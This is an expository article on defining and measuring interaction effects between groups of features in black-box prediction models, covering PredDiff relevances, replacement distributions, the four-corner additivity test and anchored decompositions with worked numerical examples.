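# Defining interaction effects between groups of features in a black-box model

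## Measuring what a group of features contributes to a prediction

In machine learning, an interaction effect between two groups of input features is the part of a model's prediction that depends on both groups together and that neither explains alone. For example, age and blood pressure interact in a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying if high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more at 50 than at 80. They do not interact if the model adds the same amount of risk for high blood pressure at every age.

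Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable, have mostly given each feature a single score. Some have since proposed measures for interactions as well. *PredDiff* (Blücher and Strodthoff, 2021) proposed one for two groups of any size, and the revised *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2022) reworked it. The 2022 paper mentions a model that takes the sequences of two proteins and predicts whether they interact physically. An interaction measure could show which stretch of one protein goes with which stretch of the other, and might point to the binding sites. Separate scores for each stretch would not show these pairings.

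Both versions build the interaction measure out of a simpler quantity, the contribution of one group of features to one prediction.

### Removing a group by replacing its values

The model f is a black box, meaning that an analyst can only give it inputs and read its outputs. The method is the same whether f is a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a plain formula. The features fall into three sets that do not overlap. Y and Z are the two groups whose interaction is in question, and X contains all the other features. Lowercase x, y and z are the values observed in the case at hand, so the prediction to explain is f(x, y, z).

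Blücher and colleagues trained a medical model on data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the logarithm of a person's relative risk of mortality. The data covered 14,407 people, with 79 features each. If Y is age and Z is systolic blood pressure, X is the other 77 features, including sex and several lab values. A group can also contain more than one feature. Y might be all the blood tests, or a patch of neighbouring pixels in an image.

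How much did this patient's age contribute to the prediction? The obvious test is to take the age away and see what the model predicts without it, but most models cannot run with an entry missing. So the analyst simulates the absence. She keeps x and z at their observed values, draws a replacement value y' for the age, and queries the model for f(x, y', z). She repeats this with fresh draws and averages the outputs. The average stands in for the prediction of a model that does not know the patient's age. Subtracting it from the original prediction gives the relevance of Y:

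R(Y) = f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z)], with y' drawn from q

E denotes the average over the draws, and q is the replacement distribution, which the PredDiff papers call the imputer. With an invented risk score, for a patient aged 70 with a blood pressure of 160, the calculation might run:

- Prediction at the observed values: f(x, 70, 160) = 30.
- Predictions with the ages 40, 50 and 60 drawn instead: 12, 16 and 23, which average 17.
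- Relevance of age: 30 − 17 = 13.

The relevance is positive when the observed value raises the prediction above the model's average prediction without it, and negative when it lowers the prediction below that average. If f does not use Y, every draw returns the original prediction, so the relevance is zero. The relevance can also be zero when f does use Y, if the effect of the observed value equals the average effect of the draws. For a classifier, a model that outputs class probabilities, the PredDiff papers subtract log probabilities instead of probabilities.

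The formula also applies to both groups at once. The analyst draws y' and z' together, averages f(x, y', z'), and subtracts that average from the original prediction to get the joint relevance of Y and Z. The interaction effect is this joint relevance minus a relevance for each group.

Each draw requires one model query. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) applied the method to image classifiers in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They used ten draws per patch and saw no significant difference with more. Even so, a single image took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network, because the method has to evaluate every patch. Blücher and Strodthoff compared 5, 50 and 200 draws on a small artificial problem. Five were enough to show the general trend of a feature's relevance, but its finer structure needed many more. They also compute error bars without extra queries by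 resampling the outputs they already have.

### Where the replacement values come from

The formula does not specify the distribution q. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats the three common choices as the same average taken over different distributions.

The choice that takes the least computation is a single reference value. Every patient's age becomes 50, say, and an image patch becomes grey. In that case q puts all its weight on one point, so one query is enough. But the result depends on which value the analyst chooses. With a reference age of 50, a 50-year-old's age contributes nothing, because replacing it leaves the input unchanged. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) notes that whatever the analyst knows about how the features are distributed has to be summarized in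 that one value.

Marginal draws take replacement values from the whole dataset and ignore the features that stay in place. For example, an analyst can pick random patients from the training set and copy their ages. This is almost as easy as using a reference value, and it reflects how common each age is. But it also produces almost impossible patients, such as a 25-year-old with the blood pressure, kidney values and medical history of an 80-year-old. The model must then extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in its training data, where nobody has checked its outputs.

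Conditional draws come from the distribution of Y given the features that stay, so the replacement ages for this patient would be the ages of people with similar records, and the combinations remain realistic. But the analyst has to estimate this distribution, and with 77 or 78 features to condition on, let alone thousands of pixels, the estimate can be badly wrong. Lin and colleagues call the estimation procedures more complex and error-prone than the alternatives. The PredDiff papers use several, including weighting training examples by their similarity to the case at hand, fitting a multivariate Gaussian, and training a separate neural network to fill in the missing values.

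Conditional draws may also make relevances less stable. Suppose moving the input by some distance never changes f by more than L times that distance. Lin and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction keeps the same bound L under a reference value or marginal draws. Under conditional draws, their bound rises to L + 2BM, where B is the largest size a prediction can have and M limits how fast the conditional distribution shifts as the observed values change. M is zero for independent features, but it can be large when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. Since this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that relevances actually become unstable.

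Conditional draws, in turn, prevent the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs from affecting the measurement. If two models agree on every realistic input, their conditional averages also agree, but their marginal averages may not. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this difference, altering models to hide the models' reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods.

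Probability theory also supports conditional draws. If a classifier's outputs are correct probabilities, averaging them over the true conditional distribution of Y gives exactly the probability of the class given only the remaining features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good reason to prefer conditional draws for studying what the remaining features reveal about the outcome, but a weaker one for studying how the function f uses its inputs, because a feature that f uses heavily can get a relevance near zero when the other features already predict its value.

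### From 2008 to PredDiff

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced the method, which became known as prediction difference analysis, in their 2008 paper *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. They removed one feature at a time and, according to Zintgraf and colleagues, considered three ways of making it unknown. They could mark it as missing, which few classifiers allow, or retrain the classifier without it, which is impractical for a large network with thousands of inputs. The third way, which later work kept, was to average over the feature's possible values. In principle, each value should be weighted by its probability given the other features, but these conditional probabilities were infeasible to model with many features, so they assumed independence and weighted each value by its overall frequency.

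Removing features one at a time can miss their joint effect on a prediction. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and both are 1. Changing either input alone does not change the output, so both get a relevance of zero, although together they determine it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example against such methods in 2010. Their alternative scores a feature by its Shapley value, a game-theoretic average of the feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. The description of *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a software package that includes both methods, calls the 2008 method fast but liable to miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly, and the Shapley method slower.

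Zintgraf and colleagues applied the older method to deep networks in 2017, with two changes. First, they replaced whole patches of pixels because they expected the loss of a single pixel to have little effect on a network, though to their surprise the effect was measurable. Second, they returned to conditional draws in a simplified form. Since a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours, they conditioned only on a slightly larger patch around the one they removed. With marginal draws, pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings came out as important, while conditional draws concentrated the relevance more tightly around the object. This evidence is visual and comes from a small number of images, and the more concentrated maps do not necessarily describe the network more accurately.

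By 2020 there were many related methods. Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what output they study and how they turn the changes into scores. In their table, prediction difference analysis removes each feature individually, replaces it with conditional draws and studies the change in the prediction itself. Occlusion, which covers part of an image, differs only in replacing the removed feature with zeros. One version of SHAP also uses conditional draws but summarizes the changes with Shapley values.

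Blücher and Strodthoff returned to the method in 2021 under the name PredDiff, which earlier authors had already used. They used one notation for both regression (predicting a number) and classification, and added the interaction measure. They considered conditional draws clearly the right choice. In 2022, with Johanna Vielhaben as a third author, they still tied the probabilistic interpretation of relevance to conditional draws, but they also reported results for marginal draws and left a detailed comparison to later work. They also reversed the sign of the interaction term, which can confuse readers comparing the two papers.

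### Interaction and correlation

Interaction and correlation are largely unrelated, though they are easy to confuse. Interaction concerns how f combines its inputs, while correlation, used loosely here for any statistical dependence, concerns which input values occur together in the data. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so the two are correlated in almost any group of patients, but a model that adds points for each has no interaction between them. A function that returns 1 only when two independent coin flips differ depends entirely on their combination, even though the flips are uncorrelated.

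The literature does not always distinguish interaction from correlation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, discuss two problems as failures to account for feature interactions. If two features are perfectly correlated, each looks unimportant when a researcher drops it and retrains the model, because the other carries the same information. If two features are complementary, each looks less important than it is when tested on its own. This usage makes sense for their purpose, which is to measure predictive power across a data set, where duplicated information matters. It does not apply to the function f itself, because a model that averages two identical columns is additive, so the columns do not interact in it even though they are perfectly correlated.

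Statistical dependence between the groups can still affect a measurement of their interaction through the distribution from which replacement values are drawn, which complicates what follows.

Single-feature scores cannot reveal an interaction, even when the features are independent. For example, two models might score the risk of a patient who is over 60 and has high blood pressure. An additive model gives 2 points for each feature, so the patient scores 4. A second model gives 2 points only to people with both, so the patient scores 2. Each feature's replacement value is "yes" or "no" with equal chance, independently of the other. Replacing age in the additive model gives 4 or 2, an average of 3, so the relevance of age is 4 − 3 = 1. Replacing age in the second model gives 2 or 0, an average of 1, so its relevance is 2 − 1 = 1. Blood pressure also has a relevance of 1 in both models.

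The two sets of scores are therefore identical, and a doctor who saw only these scores could not tell which model she had. Replacing age and blood pressure together distinguishes the models, because the joint relevance is 4 − 2 = 2 in the additive model and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the other.

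## Why an additive function should have zero interaction

Subtracting the separate relevances of age and blood pressure from their joint relevance leaves 0 for the additive risk score above and −0.5 for the one that gives points only for the combination. In 2021, Blücher and colleagues built their interaction measure on the requirement that this remainder be zero whenever the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, which they called the no-interaction property. In the revised paper, they treat this property as necessary for any sensible interaction measure.

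### Additivity between two groups

A model is additive between Y and Z if there are two functions g and h such that, for all values of the features,

f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) + h(x, z)

The function g doesn't use Z and h doesn't use Y, but both may use X, so X may interact with either group. For example, if X includes a patient's sex, the predicted risk could rise more steeply with age and with blood pressure for men than for women, and the model could still be additive between age and blood pressure. Features within a group may also interact. If Y contains age and smoking, g may multiply the two. The definition excludes only an effect of Y that changes with the value of Z.

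The functions g and h are not unique, because we can add 5 to g and subtract 5 from h, or shift any other function of x between them, without changing f. This doesn't change any relevance, because a relevance is a difference between two averages at the same x, so the shifted amount cancels.

The equation has to hold at every x, whereas a local measure fixes x at its observed value. For example, f = xyz is 0 for all y and z when x = 0, so it looks additive in y and z there, but when x = 1 it equals yz, which is not additive. Similarly, suppose two drugs interact in a model only for patients with poor kidney function. An analyst explaining the prediction for a patient with healthy kidneys will find no interaction between the drugs. This is correct for that patient, but it doesn't show that the model never combines the two drugs.

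### The four-corner test

An analyst with a black box cannot look for g and h in the formula. She can, however, choose two values for each group and query the model for all four combinations. If y runs along one axis and z along the other, the four inputs are the corners of a rectangle. With Z at z, changing y' to y changes the prediction by

f(x, y, z) − f(x, y', z)

and with Z at z', the same change in Y changes it by

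f(x, y, z') − f(x, y', z')

The four-corner difference is the effect of changing Y from y' to y at z, minus the effect of the same change at z'. It therefore adds the predictions at (y, z) and (y', z') and subtracts the other two. It is zero if the change in Y has the same effect at z and z'.

A model is additive between Y and Z if and only if this difference is zero for every choice of x, y, y', z and z'. One direction takes a single substitution. If f = g + h, the four-corner difference is

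[g(x, y) + h(x, z)] − [g(x, y') + h(x, z)] − [g(x, y) + h(x, z')] + [g(x, y') + h(x, z')]

and each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels.

For the other direction, suppose that every four-corner difference is zero. Pick any reference values y₀ and z₀ and keep them. Setting y' = y₀ and z' = z₀ and rearranging gives

f(x, y, z) = f(x, y, z₀) + [f(x, y₀, z) − f(x, y₀, z₀)]

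The first term on the right does not depend on z, so we can take it as g(x, y). The bracket does not depend on y, so we can take it as h(x, z). This completes the proof and gives explicit formulas for g and h.

The proof does not need f to be smooth or the features to be numbers, and y and z can each be a group of features. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (2018) contains the same equivalence as a lemma about groups of predictors. The second half of the proof uses only rectangles that share one reference corner, so we don't have to check every rectangle. With five age bands and four blood pressure bands, there are 60 different rectangles at each x, but checking the 12 that share a reference corner is enough.

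The one condition is that the model must accept every combination of y and z. If y and z are equal on every input the analyst considers, yz is the same function as y², so the analyst can't tell from those inputs whether the model multiplies two features or squares one.

Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, use the same quantity to check whether generative models correctly predict the outcome of combined interventions, such as pairs of drugs. For two factors with the values a and b, they write μ(a, b) for the mean response and define the additive interaction contrast as

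I(a, b; a₀, b₀) = μ(a, b) − μ(a, b₀) − μ(a₀, b) + μ(a₀, b₀)

With the reference levels a₀ and b₀ fixed, the interaction contrast is zero for all a and b exactly when μ is a function of a plus a function of b. The reference can be a zero dose or an untreated cell. Where no level is a natural reference, the contrast is averaged over all reference points in the grid. If the response is a vector, such as the activity of many genes, the contrast is a vector too.

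If a model's predictions for the four conditions have the errors e_AB, e_A, e_B and e₀, the error in its interaction, computed as the four-corner difference, is e_AB − e_A − e_B + e₀. Four predictions that are each off by 1 can therefore make the interaction wrong by 4. If all four are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel and the interaction is exactly right. So a model whose error on each condition is small relative to the total effect can still get a small interaction badly wrong.

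### Worked examples and derivatives

The function xy + x²z is additive between Y and Z, although x changes the effect of both. ReLU(y + z) is not additive. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows the four predictions for one rectangle of xy + x²z, at x = 2, and for each of two rectangles of ReLU(y + z).

| Function | y, y' | z, z' | f(y, z) | f(y', z) | f(y, z') | f(y', z') | Four-corner difference |
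|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + x²z at x = 2 | 3, 1 | 5, 1 | 26 | 22 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| ReLU(y + z) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(y + z) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the additive function, raising y from 1 to 3 adds 4 whether z is 5 or 1. At x = 3, it would add 6 for any z. For ReLU(y + z), the smaller rectangle gives zero because all four sums are at least 0, where the function equals y + z. The larger rectangle crosses the line y + z = 0, where the function's slope changes, so raising y from −1 to 1 adds 2 when z is 1 and nothing when z is −1. A nonzero result on one rectangle is enough to disprove additivity, but a non-additive function can still give zero on some rectangles.

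For smooth functions, the test can be written with derivatives. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2023), a function is additively separable exactly when its mixed partial derivative is zero, that is, when the slope in y does not change with z. For groups, this must hold for every pair of one feature from Y and one from Z. The mixed derivative is the limit of the four-corner difference divided by the rectangle's area as the rectangle shrinks to a point.

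The mixed-derivative version fails for ReLU(y + z). This function is 0 when y + z is negative and y + z when it is positive, so the mixed derivative is zero in both regions. The derivative does not exist where y + z = 0, which is where all the interaction arises. An analyst who computed it at random points would almost certainly conclude that the function is additive. Since many neural networks consist largely of ReLUs, finite differences are the safer choice.

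### Pairs, groups and larger sets

Another common definition of "interaction" applies to a set of single features instead of two groups. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) says that f contains a non-additive interaction of k features if f cannot be written as a sum of k functions, each of which leaves out a different one of those features. For k = 2, this means that f is not additive between two groups of one feature each. The paper's example is ReLU(y + z), which cannot be written as a function of y plus a function of z.

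With more features, the definitions are no longer equivalent. In the function ab + bc + ac, every pair of features interacts, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one feature. The function abc does have a three-way interaction. If group Y contains a and b, and group Z contains c and d, then the function ac is not additive between the groups, but it has no four-way interaction because it does not use b or d. The function ab has a two-way interaction, but the groups do not interact because both features belong to Y.

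Two groups of features, Y and Z, interact if and only if some feature of Y interacts with some feature of Z. Changing the features one at a time splits the four-corner difference for the groups into a sum of four-corner differences for single pairs, one feature from each group. In each pair difference, the remaining features are held at either their starting or final values. If all the pair differences are zero, so is the sum.

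Because the intermediate values matter, an analyst who tests only pairs of features at the observed input can miss an interaction between the groups. Let f = abc, where Y contains a and b, Z contains only c, and all three features are observed at 0. Testing a and c gives a difference of zero for any values, because b stays at 0. Testing b and c also gives zero, because a stays at 0. But if the analyst changes Y from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and Z from 0 to 1, the four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the difference is 1.

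Tsang and colleagues prove the four-corner test for a narrower case, in which each feature has only two possible values, the observed one and a neutral baseline. With two values, any function of one feature is a straight line, so an additive function of two features is a plane. Three corners determine the plane, and the four-corner difference is how far the fourth corner lies above or below it. The table shows a zero because ReLU(y + z) is a plane when y and z take only the values 0 and 1, so a method that uses only those values correctly finds no interaction there.

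### The argument for a zero remainder

The case for the no-interaction property rests on four premises:

1. Relevance is linear in the model. If f is the sum of g and h, the relevance of a group in f is its relevance in g plus its relevance in h, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.
2. Replacing a group has no effect on a part of the model that does not use it.
3. The draws of y' follow the same distribution whether the analyst replaces Y alone or together with Z, and the same goes for z'.
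4. An interaction effect should describe how f combines its inputs.

Suppose that f = g + h. By the first two premises, the joint relevance splits into the relevance of Y in g and the relevance of Z in h:

R(Y, Z) = {g(x, y) − E[g(x, y')]} + {h(x, z) − E[h(x, z')]}

By the third premise, replacing Y alone in f gives the expression in the first pair of braces, because h is unchanged and cancels. Replacing Z alone gives the expression in the second. Subtracting both from the joint relevance leaves zero. If another measure returned, say, 3 for this model, the 3 would come from the measure itself, because f does not combine Y and Z, and that is a defect under the fourth premise.

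Take the additive function from the table, xy + x²z, at x = 2, with observed values y = 3 and z = 5. The replacement value y' is 1 or 3 and z' is 1 or 5, each with equal chance. The term xy is 6 and averages 4 under replacement, so Y has a relevance of 2. The term x²z is 20 and averages 12, so Z has a relevance of 8. If the analyst draws y' and z' independently, the average prediction over the four combinations is 16, and the joint relevance is 26 − 16 = 10, the sum of the two separate relevances. If she draws them in linked pairs, either (1, 1) or (3, 5), the average is still 16. The joint relevance in an additive model depends only on the separate distributions of y' and z', so linking them does not change it.

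In the sampling scheme that Blücher and colleagues described in 2021, y' and z' are drawn together, and the observed value of one group is then put back to get an individual relevance. If an analyst reuses the same draws for all three relevances, the remainder for an additive model is exactly zero, even with one draw. With fresh draws for each relevance, the remainder would be zero only on average, and the analyst could mistake sampling noise for a small interaction.

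The linearity premise holds for regression, but it fails for classifiers if the relevance compares log probabilities, because the log of an average is not the average of the logs. The third premise holds automatically for marginal draws, but for conditional draws it depends on what the analyst conditions on. A careful definition can meet these conditions or work around them.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a choice about what the measure is for. Requiring the no-interaction property is reasonable if people will read the measure's results as statements about f, but a researcher who wants to know how much information two groups share about an outcome has no reason to require it.

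The property is somewhat circular, since it defines interaction as a departure from additivity and then requires a measure to agree, but the definition has a practical reason behind it. If f is additive between age and blood pressure, a doctor can state how a change in age affects a patient's score without knowing the blood pressure. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, prove related results, which they call additive recovery, for changes in one feature and in several at once. When the model is not additive between the two features, the doctor also needs the blood pressure, and a separate interaction effect becomes useful.

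The property applies to the trained model, not to the process that produced the data. A neural network fitted to perfectly additive outcomes will rarely be perfectly additive itself, and Gijsen and colleagues found that their generative models produced interactions even where the data had none. A small nonzero remainder for such a network is therefore correct.

### Additivity depends on the output scale

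All of this assumes that effects add when they do not interact. Whether effects add depends on the scale of the output. The function f = yz is not additive, because its four-corner difference is (y − y')(z − z'), which is 8 when y goes from 2 to 4 and z from 1 to 5. But for positive inputs, log f = log y + log z, so the four-corner difference of log f is zero.

This affects the NHANES mortality model, which predicts the logarithm of relative risk. Suppose that old age doubles a person's risk, high blood pressure triples it, and both together multiply it by six. The two do not interact on the model's logarithmic scale. If the model returned the relative risk itself, the four-corner difference would be 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Both answers are valid, but a health service that wants to know how many deaths it could prevent by treating high blood pressure has good reason to look at the risk itself,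 which shows that treatment saves more lives among the old.

Drug research has an established convention for the same problem. Gijsen and colleagues measure a drug's effect as a fraction between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete inhibition. Adding such fractions is a poor baseline because effects of 0.6 and 0.5 would sum to 1.1. They therefore use Bliss independence, which multiplies the fractions that survive each drug (1 − E for an effect E). In this example, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 survives, so the combined effect is 0.8. The additive contrast would be 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.3, which looks like interference between two drugs that act independently. The contrast is zero if each effect is first transformed into log(1 − E). They also note that epidemiologists have long discussed this dependence on scale as the "interaction scale".

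Some interactions remain however the output is rescaled. Take a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let t be any transformation of the output that keeps larger values larger. After the transformation, the four-corner difference is 2t(0) − 2t(1), which is never zero. Raising one input increases the output when the other is 0 and decreases it when the other is 1, and t cannot change either direction. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is therefore a more robust finding than one that changes only its size.

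### Zero remainders in models that are not additive

The no-interaction property requires an additive model to have a zero remainder, but a non-additive model can have one too. Suppose f = yz, the observed value of y is 0, and y' and z' are drawn independently from distributions with a mean of zero. The original prediction is 0. Replacing Y alone gives y'z, which averages 0. Replacing Z alone always gives 0, and replacing both gives y'z', which also averages 0. All three relevances and the remainder are therefore zero, even though the model only multiplies the two groups.

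Averaging hides the interaction in this example, but the individual draws would show it. With z = 2, y' = 1 and z' = 1, the four-corner difference is −1. With y' = −1 it is +1. An analyst who looked at the spread of these differences as well as their average would notice that they cancel. This check fails for f = xyz at x = 0 because every draw gives zero, so detecting the interaction requires a different value of x.

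### Many measures have the property

Many measures return zero for every additive model. If one measure does, so do its double, its negative and its square, and so does a useless measure that returns zero for every model. In 2021 Blücher and colleagues called the difference between joint and individual relevances a natural candidate. They acknowledged that their reasoning did not fix its sign, which they chose because it looked sensible in simple examples.

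Tsang and colleagues accept non-additivity as a way of detecting interactions but reject it as a score for what the interacting features contribute. Their example is a film review containing the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bad" alone moves a sentiment score from 0 to −2, "awful" alone moves it to −3, and both together move it to −4. The four-corner difference is −4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = +1, which is positive even though both words lower the score. This is correct as a measure of interaction, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would have done alone. But the pair's contribution, measured against a text without either word, is −4, so anyone who read the +1 as that contribution would get the sign wrong.

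In 2022 Blücher and colleagues added a second requirement, completeness, meaning that the individual relevances and the interaction effect add up to the joint relevance. The interaction effect must then equal the joint relevance minus the individual relevances, so it can no longer be doubled, squared or given the opposite sign. But it still depends on which individual relevances the analyst subtracts.

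*Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) describes minimal ways to split a function f into a sum of simpler functions. If f can be written without terms that contain a given set of variables, a minimal decomposition has no such terms. A decomposition without this property could assign all of y + z to an interaction term and still sum to the correct function. Minimality does not determine a unique decomposition, because both the anchored decomposition, which compares f with its values at a fixed reference point, and the ANOVA decomposition, which uses averages, are minimal.

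When the model is not additive, an analyst has the same two options for the individual relevance of Y. She can leave Z at its observed value or average over Z first. In the 2021 paper, Blücher and colleagues called both options obvious generalizations that preserve the no-interaction property, and they chose the observed value because it is closer to their definition of relevance.

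## Subtracting individual relevances with the other group held fixed

In an additive model f = g(Y) + h(Z), the relevance of Y equals its relevance in g for any value of Z, because h cancels when only Y changes. Most models can't be split this way. If f = yz, changing y from 3 to 0 lowers the prediction by 6 when z = 2 but doesn't change it when z = 0. The relevance of Y alone is therefore undefined until the analyst chooses how to handle Z.

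In 2021 Blücher and colleagues left Z at its observed value. This gives two fixed individual relevances:

R_fix(Y) = f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z)]

R_fix(Z) = f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y, z')]

The joint relevance replaces both groups:

R(Y, Z) = f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z')]

R_fix(Y) has the same form as the ordinary relevance R(Y) and measures how far the prediction would move if the analyst knew everything about the case except Y. The two can differ when y' is drawn conditionally. R(Y) then conditions the draws on both x and z, whereas R_fix(Y) conditions them only on x. This is because the joint relevance treats z as unknown, and the subtraction requires R_fix(Y) and the joint relevance to use the same distribution of y'. The difference disappears if Y and Z are independent given x.

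Subtracting the fixed individual relevances from the joint relevance leaves the fixed remainder:

Remainder = R(Y, Z) − R_fix(Y) − R_fix(Z)

= E[f(x, y', z)] + E[f(x, y, z')] − E[f(x, y', z')] − f(x, y, z)

The observed prediction enters once with a plus and twice with a minus, which is why one minus survives at the end. If f = g + h, the four terms become:

- E[f(x, y', z)] = E[g(x, y')] + h(x, z)
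- E[f(x, y, z')] = g(x, y) + E[h(x, z')]
- −E[f(x, y', z')] = −E[g(x, y')] − E[h(x, z')]
- −f(x, y, z) = −g(x, y) − h(x, z)

Every quantity on the right appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the remainder is zero.

The inputs in the four terms are the corners of a rectangle, with the observed values at one corner and a draw at the opposite corner. The fixed remainder is therefore the negative of the average four-corner difference over the draws.

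The 2021 measure by Blücher and colleagues has the opposite sign. It subtracts the joint relevance from the sum of the individual relevances, which gives plus the average four-corner difference. The sign doesn't matter for finding interactions, because both versions are zero for the same models and have the same size everywhere else. The later sign has the advantage that the three parts add up to the joint relevance.

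### Expanding the model around the observed input

In 2022 Blücher and colleagues derived the same quantity from an anchored decomposition, which expresses a function as a sum of terms that measure changes from one fixed point, the anchor. In PredDiff, the anchor is the observed input. Anchored decompositions are also common in numerical integration. Owen (2018), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, describes them as especially useful for functions with so many inputs that an analyst can move only a few of them away from a default value, which then serves as a natural anchor.

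With X held at x, the prediction for any other values y' and z' is

f(x, y', z') = f₀ + f_Y(y') + f_Z(z') + f_YZ(y', z')

where

- f₀ = f(x, y, z) is the observed prediction, a constant.
- f_Y(y') = f(x, y', z) − f(x, y, z) is the change in the prediction when only Y moves away from its observed value.
- f_Z(z') = f(x, y, z') − f(x, y, z) is the corresponding change for Z.
- f_YZ(y', z') is the total change when both groups move, f(x, y', z') − f₀, minus the two separate changes f_Y(y') and f_Z(z').

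The last term, written in terms of predictions, is again the four-corner difference. The four terms sum to f(x, y', z'), the left-hand side, so the expansion is exact for any function. Unlike a truncated Taylor series, it does not require the changes to be small.

Computing the four terms above takes four predictions, however many features the groups contain. A decomposition over single features would need a term for every subset of them. For the NHANES mortality model, which has 79 features, that makes 2⁷⁹ terms, about 6 × 10²³, which is far too many to compute. Blücher and colleagues show that these terms don't have to be computed individually, because all those involving a changed feature in X vanish at X = x and the others combine into the four above.

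To get from the expansion to relevances, we take the joint relevance of each term, meaning its value at the observed input minus its average over the draws. The constant has a relevance of zero. The other three terms are all zero at the observed input, so their relevances are minus their averages:

- For f_Y, this is f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z)], which is R_fix(Y).
- For f_Z, it is R_fix(Z).
- For f_YZ, it is −E[f_YZ(y', z')], which is the fixed remainder.

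Since relevance is linear in a regression model, these must add up to the relevance of f itself:

R(Y, Z) = R_fix(Y) + R_fix(Z) + remainder

Blücher and colleagues call this the completeness relation. Any quantity defined as a difference satisfies an equation of this form, because adding back the subtracted terms gives the original total. The derivation also shows that each part is the relevance of a particular function, so the interaction effect can be traced to a term of the model.

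### Uniqueness and minimality

The anchored decomposition is the only one that satisfies the annihilation property, which requires a term to be zero whenever one of its groups is at its observed value. If both groups are at their observed values, only the constant remains, so f₀ = f(x, y, z). If only Z is at its observed value, f₀ + f_Y(y') remains, which determines f_Y. The same argument determines f_Z, and f_YZ is the remainder.

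Without the condition, there are infinitely many decompositions, because we can move any function of y' from f_Y to f_YZ without changing the sum. The condition already makes the observed input the point from which every term measures change, so uniqueness is weak support for holding Z at its observed value. Blücher and colleagues argue separately for this reference point, because a different one would shift amounts between the individual relevances and the interaction effect.

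The decomposition is also minimal, meaning it has no interaction term unless the function can't be written without one. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues proved this in *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (2010) for a family of decompositions, each built from operations that remove the dependence on one variable, for example by fixing it or averaging over it. For two groups, f_YZ is therefore zero at every y' and z' if the model is additive between Y and Z.

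The converse follows from the four-corner test. Goda (2018), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, states this equivalence for the same family of operations and applies it to optimization, where an additive function lets an analyst search for the best value of each group separately. At a given x, the function f_YZ therefore distinguishes additive from non-additive models perfectly. The fixed remainder is minus the average of f_YZ, so it can be zero even for a non-additive model, because positive and negative values can cancel.

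### Why 15 and 14 add up to 17

For example, if the model is f = y + z + 2yz, with no other features, the observed values y = 3 and z = 2 give a prediction of 3 + 2 + 12 = 17. The draws y' and z' are independent and each have mean zero.

Replacing Y alone gives y' + 2 + 4y', which averages 2, so R_fix(Y) = 17 − 2 = 15. Replacing Z alone gives 3 + z' + 6z', which averages 3, so R_fix(Z) = 17 − 3 = 14. Replacing both gives an average of 0, because the average of y'z' is the product of two zero means, so the joint relevance is 17 − 0 = 17. The remainder is 17 − 15 − 14 = −12.

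The relevances are linear in f, so we can follow each part of the model through the calculation:

| | From y | From z | From 2yz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Fixed individual relevance of Y | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Fixed individual relevance of Z | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Replacing either group removes the entire product, so each individual relevance includes all 12 points of it. Their sum, 29, counts the product twice, whereas the joint relevance counts it once, and the remainder subtracts the extra copy.

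The anchored terms show the same thing. Around the observed input, f_Y(y') = 5(y' − 3), f_Z(z') = 7(z' − 2) and f_YZ(y', z') = 2(y' − 3)(z' − 2). Although y has a coefficient of 1 in the model, the slope of f_Y is 5 because the product term adds 2 × 2 when z is fixed at 2. The three terms average −15, −14 and 12, and the relevances are these values with their signs reversed: 15, 14 and −12.

Blücher and colleagues give general results for ay + az + byz in an appendix, but the printed formulas for the two individual relevances are swapped. The remainder is −byz when the observed input is the anchor.

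The remainder is −12 even though the product raises the prediction by 12, because the individual relevances add up to more than the joint relevance. This happens when each group's contribution depends on the other being present. For the same reason, in the risk score that gives 2 points only to people who are over 60 and have high blood pressure, the remainder is −0.5 for a patient with both.

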